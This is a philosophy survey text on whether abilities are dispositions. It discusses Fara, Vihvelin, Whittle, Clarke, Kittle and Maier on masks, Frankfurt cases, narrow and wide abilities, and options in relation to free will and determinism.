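A woman who can do a handstand has had too much wine, and when she tries one she falls over. The conditional analysis implies that she is unable to do a handstand, which is wrong in at least one sense. Fara compares such cases to a piece of wood in a vacuum chamber, which will not burn however hot it gets. The wood is still disposed to burn when heated, because the vacuum only masks the disposition. Likewise, the wine masks the woman's disposition to do a handstand when she tries, so she still has the ability. Vetter and Jaster regard this treatment of masks as one of the theory's main attractions.

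Vihvelin's version uses a repaired conditional that David Lewis had devised for dispositions. Roughly, someone has the ability to do X if she has some intrinsic property (one she has whatever her surroundings) such that, if she tried to do X and kept the property for long enough, her trying and the property would together cause her to do X, with nothing else needed from her. The clause about keeping the property deals with finks. A gadget that would paralyse her as soon as she tried to stand does not show that she is unable to stand now, because it would work by removing the property, which the analysis assumes she keeps.

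Smith was more interested in the capacity to have the right beliefs and desires. In one of his examples, John, a philosopher, gives a talk, gets a difficult question and goes blank. Later the answer comes to him, and he is annoyed with himself, much as Austin was over his missed putt. John learned nothing relevant in the meantime, so Smith concludes that he could have thought of the answer during the discussion. There are many nearby possible worlds in which John answers this question or one like it. If some common structure in his mind explains his success in all of them, and he had that structure when he went blank, he had the ability.

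All three wanted to defend compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true. Clarke and Reed, in *Free Will and Agential Powers*, point out that Locke, Hume and Thomas Reid had already described free will in terms of powers. Dispositions appeal to compatibilists because a thing can have a disposition even if it is determined never to display it. A lump of sugar in a dry cupboard is soluble even if the past and the laws of nature guarantee that it will never get wet. If the ability to act otherwise is a disposition like solubility, a woman who kept her hand down was able to raise it, even if determinism guaranteed that she would never try.

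This also gives compatibilists an answer to van Inwagen's consequence argument. He argues that if determinism is true, what we do follows from the past and the laws of nature, and since nobody is able to change either, nobody is able to do anything other than what she does. But the woman is disposed to raise her hand when she tries to, and she isn't disposed to change the laws of nature when she tries to. So on Fara's formula, she can have the ability to raise her hand without having the ability to change the laws, even if raising it would have required the laws or the past to be different.

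### Clarke's objection

Clarke replied in *Dispositions, Abilities to Act, and Free Will* (2009). Suppose that something would stop a person from doing A if she tried, and that neither its presence nor its power to stop her is up to her. For instance, a pianist sits down at a piano without knowing that the caretaker has locked the lid. Clarke grants that she keeps a capacity, an unimpaired competence to play, but he says of someone in this position that "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity". In an ordinary sense, the pianist can't play, and that sense seems to matter to whether she was free to play.

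The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the new dispositionalists could reply that their theory is about general ability and that the pianist lacks only a specific ability. This reply would defend the theory but make it much less useful to them, because their opponents already accept that general abilities are compatible with determinism.

The theory may not succeed even for general abilities. Vetter and Jaster point out that a disposition normally has to show itself fairly reliably under the right conditions. Usain Bolt is able to match his record time, but he almost always fails when he tries. A poet may write one great poem in her life, and it may come to her over lunch after months of fruitless trying. It would be odd to say she is disposed to write great poems when she tries. A defender could reply that one success in a thousand attempts is sometimes enough for a disposition,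 but then many people would be disposed to do things they almost never manage.

### Global and local abilities

Whittle wrote "Dispositional Abilities" without knowing of Clarke's paper, and the two papers agree on much. Whittle went further by working out a version of the distinction between general and specific ability that applies to objects such as glasses and bricks as well as to people.

A global ability concerns what someone is able to do across a large range of circumstances, and a local ability concerns what she is able to do in particular ones. Whittle writes local abilities with hyphens to show that the circumstances are part of the ability itself. For example, if Sally sings well but freezes whenever her aunt is present, she lacks the local ability-to-sing-when-her-aunt-is-present. She still has the global ability to sing, even while her aunt is there, because she can sing in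 plenty of other situations.

To make this more exact, Whittle borrows an account of dispositions from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman. On their account, a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of "C-cases". A C-case is one precise way for the condition to come about. For a fragile glass, it might be a fall from a certain height, at a certain angle, onto a certain kind of floor. For an ability, the condition can be a decision or an attempt. The definitions then differ only in which cases count:

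- A thing has a *global* disposition if it has properties in virtue of which it would respond in a suitable proportion of all the C-cases.
- It has a *fairly local* disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the C-cases in which certain circumstances are held fixed, such as the aunt's presence.
- It has an *all-in local* disposition if it would standardly respond in a single type of C-case, which specifies every variable in the state of the thing, its surroundings and the stimulus.

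There is no set figure for a suitable proportion. Whittle agrees with Manley and Wasserman that it depends on the context in which someone is speaking, so a vase may be fragile by the standards of a china shop but not by those of a building site. Between the global and the all-in local there is a continuous range. (Kittle later objected that "global" runs together two ideas.)

A person can have a global ability without the local one, as Sally does, or a local ability without the global one. Whittle imagines that Sally fails to clear a five-foot bar in almost all circumstances, but clears it every time one fortunate set of circumstances recurs. Sally then has a local ability to make the jump but no global one. Similarly, a sturdy brick may shatter if tapped on its one weak spot, and a fragile glass may reliably bounce if it lands at just the right angle.

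The jump is a problem for anyone who defines a specific ability as a general ability plus an opportunity. The jumper can clear the bar here and now, and not by luck, but she lacks the general competence at five-foot jumps that the definition requires. A very narrow competence, at five-foot jumps in just those conditions, would be the same thing as her local ability.

Whittle distinguishes local ability from Mele's simple ability, which a single successful jump would prove, because a local ability requires a reliable connection between the circumstances and the result. Reliability is a sign of skill only if some of the circumstances can vary, so this requirement works well for fairly local abilities but excludes less than it seems to at the all-in end of the range. When a woman rolls a six, the exact movement of her hand and the exact surface of the table probably determine how the die lands.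 If we hold all of that fixed, she will roll a six every time. She then seems to have the all-in local ability to roll a six, although she has no more control over the die than before.

The distinction also settles an argument about masks. Lewis thought a careful definition of a poison should say that it kills people who swallow it *without its antidote*. Others preferred to say that a poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it, and that an antidote masks this disposition. Whittle thinks both sides are partly right. The global disposition to kill can be masked, because the poison would still kill in many other cases, but an all-in local disposition can't be, because the antidote is already part of the description of the case. If the antidote reliably works there, the poison isn't disposed to kill in that kind of case at all. So whether an obstacle masks a person's ability or shows that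 they lack it depends on whether the ability is global or all-in local.

### Jones and the device

Fara had used masks to answer Frankfurt's examples, in which someone seems responsible although she could not have done otherwise. In the version Whittle discusses, a scientist called Black puts a device in Jones's brain. If Jones wavers in his plan to kill the Mayor, the device will force him to go through with it. He doesn't waver, so the device stays inactive, and he kills the Mayor. According to Fara, the device is only a potential mask. Jones keeps his disposition to do otherwise when he tries to, just as the wood keeps its disposition to burn, so he had the ability to do otherwise all along.

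Whittle's argument against this defence has four steps:

1. What the dispositional theory gives Jones is a global ability to do otherwise. He would succeed in many situations, since Black is absent from most of them.
2. When someone's circumstances are out of the ordinary, the ability that bears on his responsibility is his ability in those circumstances.
3. With the device in place and working, Jones would fail whenever he tried to do otherwise, so he lacks the local ability.
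4. The theory therefore hasn't shown that Jones had the kind of ability to do otherwise that responsibility might require.

For the second step she describes Ben, an excellent swimmer who watches a child drown while he is tied to a chair. Whether he is to blame depends on his ability to swim while tied up, not on his global ability to swim. Someone could reply that the ropes temporarily remove even his global ability, but then Frankfurt can say that the device does the same to Jones, and a dispositionalist needs a reason to treat the two cases differently.

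Ben's case shows that a global ability isn't enough for blame, and Whittle argues that it isn't necessary either. Conditioning in a concentration camp has left Olive unable to disobey orders, except the rare ones that come from Derek. One day Derek tells her to smash some windows, and she does, knowing she is free to refuse. In most situations she would fail if she tried to disobey, so she lacks the global ability to do otherwise. She still seems responsible for smashing the windows, and the obvious reason is that she could have refused Derek.

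Smith has a good reason for treating Ben and Jones differently. The ropes are holding Ben down, whereas the device does nothing to Jones. It is a "standby cause", so Smith thinks we should ignore it and consider what Jones would do if it weren't there. Vihvelin reaches a similar result by arguing that abilities depend on a person's intrinsic properties, which she thinks Black's presence doesn't change.

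Whittle replies that something inactive can still affect what is possible. Suppose that an oven's "on" switch triggers a self-destruct mechanism, and that nobody ever turns the oven on. The mechanism never activates, but because of it the oven can't heat food. It also doesn't help to say that Jones has the ability to do otherwise given that the device stays inactive. The device stays inactive only because he doesn't try to do otherwise, and trying would activate it.

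The oven is a slightly unfair example, because Whittle stipulates that the mechanism is an integral part of it. Vihvelin could accept that such an oven is unable to heat food and attribute that to its intrinsic properties. But we can change the example so that an ordinary oven is plugged into a socket wired to a bomb. In one sense this oven can heat food, like any other of the same model. In another sense it can't, because using it would set off the bomb. The oven still has this local inability even though the danger is now outside it, so Smith and Vihvelin still have to explain why we should judge Jones by his global ability.

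Whittle admits that she hasn't ruled out every ability to do otherwise that a dispositionalist might propose, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. She also doesn't conclude that Jones is blameless. If he is responsible without the local ability, Frankfurt was right that responsibility doesn't require that ability.

### Making the disposition local

Fara could object that his formula was already about local abilities, because it includes "circumstances C". If the device is part of C, the formula concerns what Jones is able to do while the device is in his head.

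Whittle replies that the phrase can be read in two ways. It might mean that Jones, who is now in C, has a disposition to do otherwise when he tries. This is true, but the disposition is global, and C is only where he happens to be when he has it. Or it might mean that he has a disposition to do-otherwise-in-C. That disposition would be local, but he doesn't have it, because no attempt would succeed while the device worked. Fara needs a local ability that Jones has, and neither reading provides one.

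The same ambiguity arises in the case of the woman who has drunk too much wine. She has the disposition to do a handstand when she tries, but not the more specific disposition to do one when she tries after drinking too much wine. If we read the formula with C built into the disposition, the wine is no longer a mask.

This defeats Fara's use of the formula but not the idea that abilities are dispositions. Whittle's own definitions treat local abilities as dispositions too, with more of the circumstances held fixed. A dispositionalist who adopts them can also answer Clarke's objection about external obstacles. The pianist has the global ability to play but lacks the local ability to play with the lid locked, which is the ability Clarke finds missing. But the dispositionalist can then no longer dismiss an obstacle as a mask, and Fara's defence of Jones's ability depended on doing so.

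### Phobias and determinism

Local dispositions don't help as much when the obstacle prevents the person from trying. Whittle discusses Alice, whose phobia leaves her unable to decide to pick up a spider, just as Lehrer's man is unable to choose red candy. Fara denies that she has the ability, because he thinks nothing is disposed to respond to conditions it can't be in. He says a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped, because it can't be dropped. Vetter and Jaster report that Clarke finds this implausible, since salt in an unbreakable container is surely still soluble.

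Even if Fara is right about the ball, Whittle thinks his answer proves too much. If Black's device would stop Jones from even considering sparing the Mayor, then Jones can't try to spare the Mayor, just as Alice can't try to pick up the spider. Yet Fara wants to say that Jones has the ability and Alice doesn't. He can't distinguish the cases by how long the obstacles last, because the phobia and the device might each last only a week. Nor can he distinguish them by saying that the phobia is inside Alice, since putting a device into someone's brain may well change the brain.

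Vihvelin responds to cases like this by saying that "able" depends on context. Vetter and Jaster apply this answer to van Inwagen's comatose patient. If the coma leaves the machinery for raising her arm intact, then in one sense she can raise it but can't choose to. In a more ordinary sense she can't raise it, because she has lost other dispositions we expect an agent to have, such as the disposition to form intentions in response to her desires and beliefs.

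But the coma might leave those dispositions in place as well. Vetter and Jaster imagine one that preserves every mechanism by which one mental state leads to another, and only prevents Betty from having any mental states to start with. She keeps all her dispositions for adding 279 and 315 in her head, but there is still a good sense in which she can't do the sum. They conclude that abilities differ from dispositions because a person with an ability has to be able to start the action. Salt, by contrast, is soluble even if nothing ever puts it in water, and it doesn't have to get there by itself.

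This matters for determinism because a compatibilist needs to distinguish Alice from people who act freely. Whittle's example is Stella, who decides to steal after careful thought. Nobody is forcing her, she has no mental disorder, and she has often refrained from stealing in similar situations. Suppose that determinism is true, that Stella has a certain neurological property, P, and that by a law of nature anyone with P in her circumstances will decide to steal. A dispositionalist will say that P only masks her ability to decide against stealing. An incompatibilist can answer that if Alice's phobia takes away her ability to decide to hold the spider, P takes away Stella's ability to decide not to steal, because with P, in those circumstances, she never refrains.

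Whittle complains that dispositionalists haven't explained what it is to be able to decide. That is a little harsh on Vihvelin, whose list of dispositions to reason and form intentions at least begins to explain it. The list also suggests a difference between Stella and Alice. Stella might well have refrained if she had seen a policeman, whereas no reason anyone could offer Alice would get her to pick up the spider. The incompatibilist will reply that a policeman would have changed the circumstances. But the cases of Ben and Alice give us no reason to hold that much fixed. To judge Ben fairly, we need to keep the ropes in place, but not every detail of his past, and Whittle agrees that nothing in her argument supports the incompatibilist's demand for an all-in local ability.

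That demand is also stronger than her definition of an all-in local disposition suggests. Even if nobody ever drops a glass, we can describe its fall in complete detail and ask whether it would break. But if determinism is true and we hold Stella's whole past and the laws of nature fixed, there is no possible case in which she decides to refrain, so we can't ask whether she would succeed. Gardner reached much the same result by counting everything that explains an action as an impediment to acting differently. A compatibilist therefore has to hold the ropes and the locked lid fixed without holding P fixed, and the 2010 paper gives no general rule for doing so.

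### Whittle's later view

In *Freedom & Responsibility in Context* (2021), Whittle keeps the idea of local abilities but argues that the speaker's context determines how local they have to be. Saying that someone can do A means that her doing A is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts. Whittle defines an all-in ability as an ability together with the opportunity to use it in the type of circumstances present. A person has the opportunity if nothing prevents her from using the ability, and what counts as preventing her also depends on context. In 2010 context settled what proportion of cases was suitable, but in the book it affects nearly everything, including whether the consequence argument is sound. Whittle therefore holds that the question of whether free will is compatible with determinism has no single answer.

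She also gives local abilities a larger part in responsibility. To have the control that responsibility requires, a person must typically have the local ability to recognise the relevant reasons and, if she acts badly, the local ability to respond to them. People like Jones are exceptions. Like an addict, he may lack the local ability to do otherwise, but the addiction helps cause what the addict does, whereas the device plays no part in causing what Jones does. This is close to Smith's point about standby causes. Whittle had denied that Smith's point showed Jones was able to do otherwise, but she now uses it to explain why he is responsible even if he wasn't.

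The relevant context is the speaker's, not that of the person being discussed. A prosecutor who says that Stella could have refrained and a neurologist who says that she couldn't may therefore both be right, and so may people who disagree about whether she is to blame. Vihvelin had by then taken a less flexible approach. According to Franklin's review of her 2013 book, *Causes, Laws, and Free Will*, she holds that free will requires both a bundle of dispositions and surroundings without obstacles.

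## Vihvelin's narrow and wide abilities, 2013

In *Causes, Laws, and Free Will*, Vihvelin distinguishes the abilities a person brings to a situation from what she can do in that situation. She has the *narrow* ability to do something if she has enough skill or know-how to do it without relying on luck, and is physically and psychologically capable of using it. She has the *wide* ability if she also has the means and the opportunity, and nothing outside her stands in the way.

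Kittle (2015), in *Free will and the ability to do otherwise*, imagines locking Olivia in her office. She is awake, can walk and knows how to turn a door handle, so in Vihvelin's terms she still has the narrow ability to leave. She loses the wide ability when the door is locked, although nothing in her has changed.

Vihvelin takes narrow abilities to be intrinsic. If two people are intrinsic duplicates, alike down to the last atom, and are governed by the same laws of nature, they have the same narrow abilities. Suppose Olivia has a duplicate whose office door is open. Both women have the narrow ability to leave, but only the duplicate has the wide ability. The laws must be the same because an exact copy of Olivia might be unable to walk under different ones.

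Clarke suggests that Vihvelin may simply be stipulating that duplicates share their narrow abilities. "Narrow ability" is her own term, so she can refuse to apply it to any ability that duplicates might not share. But that leaves open how many of our abilities are narrow.

### Skill, fitness and opportunity

Kittle's *Abilities to do otherwise* gives an example showing that narrow ability is not the same as general ability, even if wide ability is the same as specific ability. Selene and Tom are equally good cyclists, but Tom has just finished a bottle of vodka and can hardly stand. Both have the skill of riding a bike, but only Selene has the narrow ability to ride one. If someone then locks Selene in her house, she keeps the narrow ability but loses the wide one.

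Vihvelin's scheme therefore has three levels, which we might call skill, present fitness and opportunity. A narrow ability consists of skill and fitness, and a wide ability adds opportunity. Here is how they apply to a pianist, with a beginner for comparison:

| | Skill | Narrow ability | Wide ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pianist, awake and sober at an open piano | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pianist, awake and sober, but the lid is locked | Yes | Yes | No |
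| Pianist, drunk or asleep at an open piano | Yes | No | No |
| Someone who never learned, at an open piano | No | No | No |

Vihvelin's account improves on the two-way distinction, which puts the cyclist's broken leg and the tennis player's missing racquet in the same category. For Vihvelin, the broken leg removes a narrow ability, while the missing racquet removes only a wide one.

Sources disagree about whether Vihvelin's narrow abilities are the same as general abilities. In a later paper, Kittle says that "narrow ability" is roughly Vihvelin's term for a general ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two, because someone can lack a narrow ability at a particular time and still have the general ability. Vetter and Jaster also distinguish them, saying that when we get drunk, we lose the narrow ability to do a handstand but keep the general one.

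Vihvelin's text supports keeping general and narrow abilities apart. She says that having the skill, competence or know-how is enough for what people commonly call a general ability, and that "an accomplished pianist doesn't forget how to play piano when her fingers are broken". Such a pianist has the general ability but lacks the narrow one, because she is in no condition to use her competence. Kittle counts narrow abilities as general because a person can have them without an opportunity to use them, which is his condition for calling an ability general. But someone who drinks a bottle of vodka keeps her general abilities in the usual sense, even if she loses the narrow ones until the next morning.

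The encyclopedia's explanation also differs slightly from Vihvelin's. It suggests that someone who lacks a narrow ability now may keep the general ability because she has the narrow one at most other times. Elsewhere it describes a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but could still teach others to ski. On the encyclopedia's explanation, he seems to have lost the general ability, because he has lost the narrow one for good. If know-how is enough, as Vihvelin says, he still has the general ability. Most people would probably say that he knows how to ski but can't any more, which suggests that know-how is not enough for a general ability.

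### A formula for narrow ability

Vihvelin believes that narrow abilities are dispositions or bundles of them. For what she calls "a highly interesting subset" of them, the disposition is one to do the thing in response to trying to do it. Her formula for these abilities, slightly rearranged, is:

*S has, at time t, the narrow ability to do R in response to trying if and only if S has some intrinsic property B at t such that, in a suitable proportion of the test cases in which S tries to do R and keeps B until some later time, S's trying and S's having B are together an S-complete cause of S's doing R.*

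Nadia, a trained pianist, is awake and sober in a hotel room with no piano. Does she have the narrow ability to play a scale?

The property B is whatever in Nadia would help cause her to play when she tries, presumably the state of her hands and the connections that years of practice have left in her brain. "S-complete", an idea from Lewis, means that nothing else inside Nadia has to contribute, although things outside her, such as the piano's strings, may have to.

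On Vihvelin's unusual account of trying, Nadia tries to play when she has an intention or desire to play here and now, and that intention or desire causes at least the beginning of something she believes will get her closer to playing. If her intention makes her lift her hands towards the keys, the intention counts as the trying. Clarke points out that some philosophers think an attempt to raise your arm is part of raising it, and others think a successful attempt is the raising itself. The attempt doesn't cause the action on either view. Vihvelin needs trying to cause the action, as a knock causes a glass to break, so Clarke lets her treat "trying" as a technical term.

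As in Vihvelin's earlier version, the requirement that Nadia keep B is meant to deal with finks. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) credit the idea to Lewis. Because of this requirement, Nadia still has the narrow ability even if a gadget would paralyse her hands as soon as she tried to play.

Clarke has a good counterexample to this part of the formula. Sam can normally raise his right arm, but today a bundle of nerves between his brain and his shoulder is loose. The nerves are still connected, but they would disconnect if he tried to raise the arm. The formula implies that he has the narrow ability to raise it, because he has the connection now and the arm would rise if he tried and the connection lasted.

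Vihvelin could accept this and say that Sam, like Nadia with the gadget, has the ability until he tries to use it. But Nadia's gadget is outside her, which explains why she lacks the *wide* ability. Sam's surroundings are as friendly as they could be, so if he has the narrow ability, he has the wide one too. Vihvelin's scheme then can't explain why he is unable to raise his arm.

The formula would test Nadia in cases where she has a working piano and nobody is holding the lid shut. In Vihvelin's own example, a test case for cycling contains a bicycle, somewhere to ride it, and no bullies waiting to knock the cyclist off. Including these conditions is the main advance on the simple conditional analysis, which implied that the tennis player miles from a court could not serve. As Clarke notes, the formula is somewhat circular, since "interference" is as hard to define here as it was for the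 kazoo. It might still be true, but it doesn't explain ability in wholly different terms.

Nadia also doesn't have to succeed every time. Vihvelin's 2004 analysis allowed no exceptions, but her 2013 formula requires success only in a "suitable proportion" of cases, an idea she takes from Manley and Wasserman. Clarke asks how we are to measure the proportion. There may be uncountably many possible cases in which Nadia plays the scale and uncountably many in which she fumbles it, and dividing one infinity by another doesn't give a percentage. We need to weight the cases, and different weightings can give different answers. Manley and Wasserman suggest giving far-fetched cases less weight, since a vase isn't fragile merely because a meteorite ten kilometres wide would break it. Clarke says that Vihvelin doesn't discuss the problem.

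Clarke also thinks the proportion makes much of the rest unnecessary. Most possible cases contain no gadgets or bullies, so including the ones that do won't affect the result much. This simplification would deal with Sam if every case starts with his nerves as they are, because he would then fail in nearly all of them. Vihvelin would still need test cases to supply the piano.

### Drunk and asleep at the piano

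If Nadia has a piano but has drunk a great deal of wine, she doesn't have the narrow ability to play the scale. Test cases exclude only *extrinsic* interference, and the wine is inside her, so we can't ignore it. In most of the test cases, she tries to play the scale and hits the wrong notes.

This works only if she is drunk in all the test cases, and the formula doesn't quite guarantee that. It requires her to keep B, but if B is just her trained hands and brain, she also has it when she is sober. Manley and Wasserman avoid the problem by starting each case with all the object's actual intrinsic properties, and Vihvelin needs a similar rule.

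Sleep is a harder case than drunkenness, because a drunk pianist can try to play and fail, but a sleeping one normally has to wake up before she can try. So in the test cases Nadia is awake when she tries, and she plays the scale. The formula therefore seems to imply that she has the narrow ability while she is asleep. But Clarke reports that on Vihvelin's account a guitarist who is sound asleep lacks the narrow ability to play.

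The sleeper raises the same problem as the comatose patient. If Vihvelin again replies that the sleeper lacks other dispositions in the bundle, Vetter and Jaster's answer still applies, because sleep too might leave all those dispositions in place.

It would be simpler to add that Nadia must be in a condition to try. Clarke has an independent argument for something like this requirement. A medieval knight, as clever and agile as other knights, is not able to look around for an iPhone, because he has no idea what one is and so can't form the intention to look for one. The absence of iPhones isn't what prevents him, since people often look for things that aren't there. Yet if he did try, he would probably manage it, and Clarke sees no reason why he wouldn't satisfy the formula.

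Vihvelin denies that a narrow ability to do something always requires a narrow ability to try to do it. One worry is that this requirement would start a regress, because trying would then require an ability to try to try, and so on. Clarke answers that there is no regress of abilities to act, since trying, as Vihvelin defines it, begins with having a desire or intention, and we often acquire those without doing anything. For example, when you arrive at your office in the morning, you come to intend to open the door without first deciding to. The power to acquire such an intention is a disposition but not an ability to act. So Vihvelin could accept the requirement and still hold that abilities are dispositions. She would only have to admit that the disposition to succeed when one tries isn't enough for a narrow ability.

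### Whether it is up to us

Vihvelin extends the dispositionalist defence of compatibilism from narrow abilities to wide ones. Determinism doesn't imply that whenever you don't drive to the shop for milk, your car has broken down or the shop is closed. So it seems to leave us with plenty of wide abilities that we don't use. Vihvelin suggests that anyone who thinks otherwise is picturing determinism as something like an invisible force field that always surrounds us.

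Clarke agrees that determinism is nothing like a force field, and concludes that incompatibilists shouldn't state their view in terms of narrow and wide abilities. They should say instead that, if determinism is true, it is never up to us whether we exercise the abilities we have. Vihvelin herself sometimes describes free will this way, saying that it is up to us which of several alternatives we choose.

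To show that wide ability and being "up to us" can come apart, Clarke returns to the man who can't bring himself to touch red candy. Vihvelin thinks that the man has a disability of the will but not of the body. He isn't able to choose the candy on the basis of reasons, but he keeps the narrow ability to take it as the upshot of choosing to. The bowl is in front of him, so he has the wide ability too. But if he can take the candy only by choosing to, and he can't choose to, it isn't up to him whether he takes it. (Clarke also wonders whether Vihvelin should grant him the narrow ability at all, because her definition requires the psychological capacity to use one's know-how.)

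Vihvelin can answer the candy example, because she thinks free will requires a bundle of abilities and this man lacks an important one. She says we have control over what we do because we have the kinds of dispositions that creatures with minds have, such as dispositions to deliberate, to weigh ends and to criticise our own motives. However, her formula doesn't cover the missing ability. People don't normally decide to do something by first intending to decide to do it, so the ability to decide isn't, in general, a disposition to decide when one tries to.

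Clarke has a deeper worry about dispositions. Whether a vase breaks when something hits it depends on how fragile it is and how hard the blow is, and none of this is up to the vase. Making the process partly random wouldn't help. If our abilities have the same structure as fragility, Clarke doesn't see how adding more of them makes anything up to us. He admits that this problem doesn't come from determinism, so it isn't an argument for incompatibilism. It also doesn't undermine the distinction between narrow and wide abilities, but it casts doubt on Vihvelin's further claim that a rich enough set of both is all that free will requires.

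### One set of test cases or many

Kittle's objection concerns the test cases. He describes Marty, who can memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards but fails whenever there is too much noise. The noise might be interfering with Marty's ability, in which case we should leave noisy cases out of the test, or his failure might show that he lacks the ability.

Kittle thinks the answer depends on which ability we mean. Marty can memorise cards in quiet, which is all he needs for a memory competition, but to use his memory in a casino he would need to be able to memorise them whether or not there is noise, and he can't. Both abilities are intrinsic. Vihvelin hopes to find the right test cases by excluding whatever would interfere, but we can't tell what counts as interference until we have settled the circumstances against which we judge whether someone has an ability. Kittle calls these the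 definitional circumstances. He complains that she ties each ability to a single set of circumstances and so overlooks all the others.

The objection is sound, but Vihvelin can meet it easily. Kittle concedes that Vihvelin never explicitly says that each ability has only one set of test circumstances. He infers it from her method. She also says that when we call a match disposed to light when struck, we aren't claiming anything about what it would do under water or on the moon. She therefore accepts that these claims concern a limited range of circumstances, and she already holds that "able" depends on context. She could say that the context selects the test cases, including noisy ones at the casino and excluding them at the competition. The formula would then describe a family of narrow abilities, and any two duplicates would still share all of them.

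Kittle thinks the mistake matters most in Vihvelin's own example, in which Jones went for a walk instead of a bike ride. Someone was standing by to make him walk if he came close to deciding to ride. Vihvelin says Jones was able to ride because he had the narrow ability. Kittle replies that Jones had the ability to ride in ordinary conditions but lacked the more detailed ability to ride when such an intervener is present. He says that when an agent's situation matches the definitions of both abilities, the more detailed one takes precedence, so Jones couldn't have gone for a ride.

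But nobody has the ability to ride a bike in the presence of someone who would always prevent it. Jones's duplicate, on a street with no intervener, also lacks this ability. The important difference between them is in their surroundings, since only Jones is near an intervener. Vihvelin could therefore say that both have the narrow ability to ride in ordinary conditions and that only the duplicate has the wide one.

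This would answer the charge that she has picked the wrong narrow ability, but it wouldn't help her show that Jones could have done otherwise. She says that free will requires wide abilities, and by her own definition Jones lacks the wide ability to ride his bike, because his surroundings are not friendly to riding. According to Kittle, she allows that the relevant wide abilities are sometimes only abilities to try to do something. But the intervener would act before Jones had decided to ride, so at most he could have begun to consider it, and that is hardly an alternative to walking.

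### When the surroundings seem to be part of the ability

The duplicate test assumes that we can separate what an agent contributes from what her surroundings contribute. This is easy with a pianist and a piano, but harder with an example in Kittle's later paper. The paper quotes a conversation between a doctor and the husband of a patient whose hands have become almost useless. The doctor is shocked to hear that the patient can write, which she does by touching the keys of a specially sensitive keyboard with a "wand".

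If the keyboard is like Nadia's piano, it gave this woman an opportunity, and she had the narrow ability to write all along, assuming she needed no training to use it. A pen is a machine for writing too, and we don't think people lose a narrow ability when they put one down. So she could have had the ability even though it seems she couldn't write at all without the keyboard.

If a piano turned random taps into Chopin, someone who had never had a lesson could produce a nocturne on it, but it would be silly to credit her with a narrow ability to play Chopin, since the piano would presumably be doing the playing. So we need to know how much help a person can get and still be doing the thing herself, and we can't learn that by examining her hands and brain. The property in her is intrinsic, but whether it amounts to an ability to write depends on what we count as writing and what equipment we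 allow in the test cases.

Kittle also borrows an example from the sociologist Harry Collins. Cycling on a busy road involves making eye contact with drivers in the right way, and the conventions may differ between cultures. A cyclist who moves abroad may be unable to ride safely in traffic until she learns the local signals. But she still has an internal ability that a duplicate of her would share, the ability to ride among drivers who use the signals she knows. We have to mention the drivers to specify this ability, but she can have it without being near them.

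Abilities that involve particular thoughts are a more serious problem. According to externalism about content, what a person is thinking about depends partly on her history and surroundings, and Clarke notes that this might prevent some abilities from being narrow. Suppose Nadia has an intrinsic duplicate on a distant planet that has never had contact with ours, where another composer wrote a piece with the same notes as the *Moonlight Sonata*. If externalism is true, the duplicate can't think about Beethoven, because nothing in her life connects her with him. She therefore can't intentionally play a sonata *by Beethoven*, although her fingers would move exactly as Nadia's do.

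Vihvelin could again point to an ability that the two women share, here the ability to play those notes. That is enough for many purposes, but it differs from the ability to decide to play Beethoven rather than Schubert tonight, which only Nadia has. Her duplicate lacks more than an opportunity, which is all that Olivia lacks behind her locked door. Opening the door would change what Olivia can do without changing anything in her mind, whereas introducing the duplicate to Beethoven's work would give her something new to think about. If externalism is true, then, some abilities to choose are neither narrow abilities nor part of the friendly surroundings that turn a narrow ability into a wide one.

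## Maier's account of ability in terms of options, 2015 to 2022

In *The Agentive Modalities* (2015), John Maier starts with a person's options, meaning what she is in a position to do here and now, and defines general ability in terms of them. Vihvelin, Austin and Mele work in the opposite order. Vihvelin explains a wide ability as a narrow ability plus friendly surroundings, and Austin and Mele similarly explain a specific ability as a general ability plus an opportunity.

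His example is Rachel, who speaks Mandarin but can't speak it at the moment because of a dose of novocaine, an anaesthetic. Taylor Cyr, in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, reports how Maier defines the ability she still has:

*S has the general ability to do A if and only if doing A is an option for S in a suitable proportion of similar circumstances.*

Rachel does not have the option of speaking Mandarin now because her mouth is numb. But in most similar circumstances her mouth is not numb and she does have the option, so she has the general ability to speak Mandarin.

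Maier calls the kinds of possibility that belong to agents "agentive modality", and he defines the other kinds in terms of options too. Someone has the *potentiality* to speak Mandarin if a series of actions, each an option for her, would give her the general ability to speak it. The series might be enrolling in a class and practising every day. She has a *skill* if she has a general ability partly because of what she knows, as a translator does.

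### What an option is

In *Ability, Modality, and Genericity*, Maier (2018) explains that a person's options are the actions open to her in her actual situation. In Maier's example, someone deciding how to get to work can take the bus, or pay more and take the train, but she can't take a helicopter at any price because there isn't one. She may be able to ride a bicycle, but cycling to work is not an option if no bicycle is available.

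People can have options they don't know about. If a glass in front of someone contains gin, she has the option of drinking gin, even if she has good reason to think it is petrol. People can also have options they have never considered. Cyr had the option of doing some jumping jacks a few minutes earlier, although the idea never occurred to him.

Options are therefore very close to specific abilities. Jaster reads them that way, and reports that Maier confirmed it in conversation.

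### Which ability comes first

Maier wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities and revised it with Sophie Kikkert in 2025. The entry contrasts two ways of relating general and specific ability. New dispositionalists seem to treat general ability as more basic, so that a specific ability is a general ability plus something else, such as an opportunity. Maier treats specific ability as more basic, so that a general ability is a specific ability that someone has across a range of circumstances.

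Both orders give the right verdicts about the two tennis players, but they differ when someone can do something on one occasion without being good at it. Whittle's Sally, who can clear a five-foot bar only in one fortunate set of circumstances, was a problem for the dispositional order. Maier can explain her case, because the jump is an option for her in those circumstances and in few others.

The dispositional order has an advantage in explaining what someone can do. If we ask why the player at the service line can serve, a natural answer is that she has learned how. But if her general ability is only a pattern of options, it can't explain those options, just as a team's good record can't explain why it won one of the matches in that record. Maier could reply that her training and arm strength explain each option, so her ability doesn't need to. He accepts that someone who is unable to ride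 a unicycle won't typically have the option of riding one to work. On his view, whatever rules out that option today would also rule it out on most other days.

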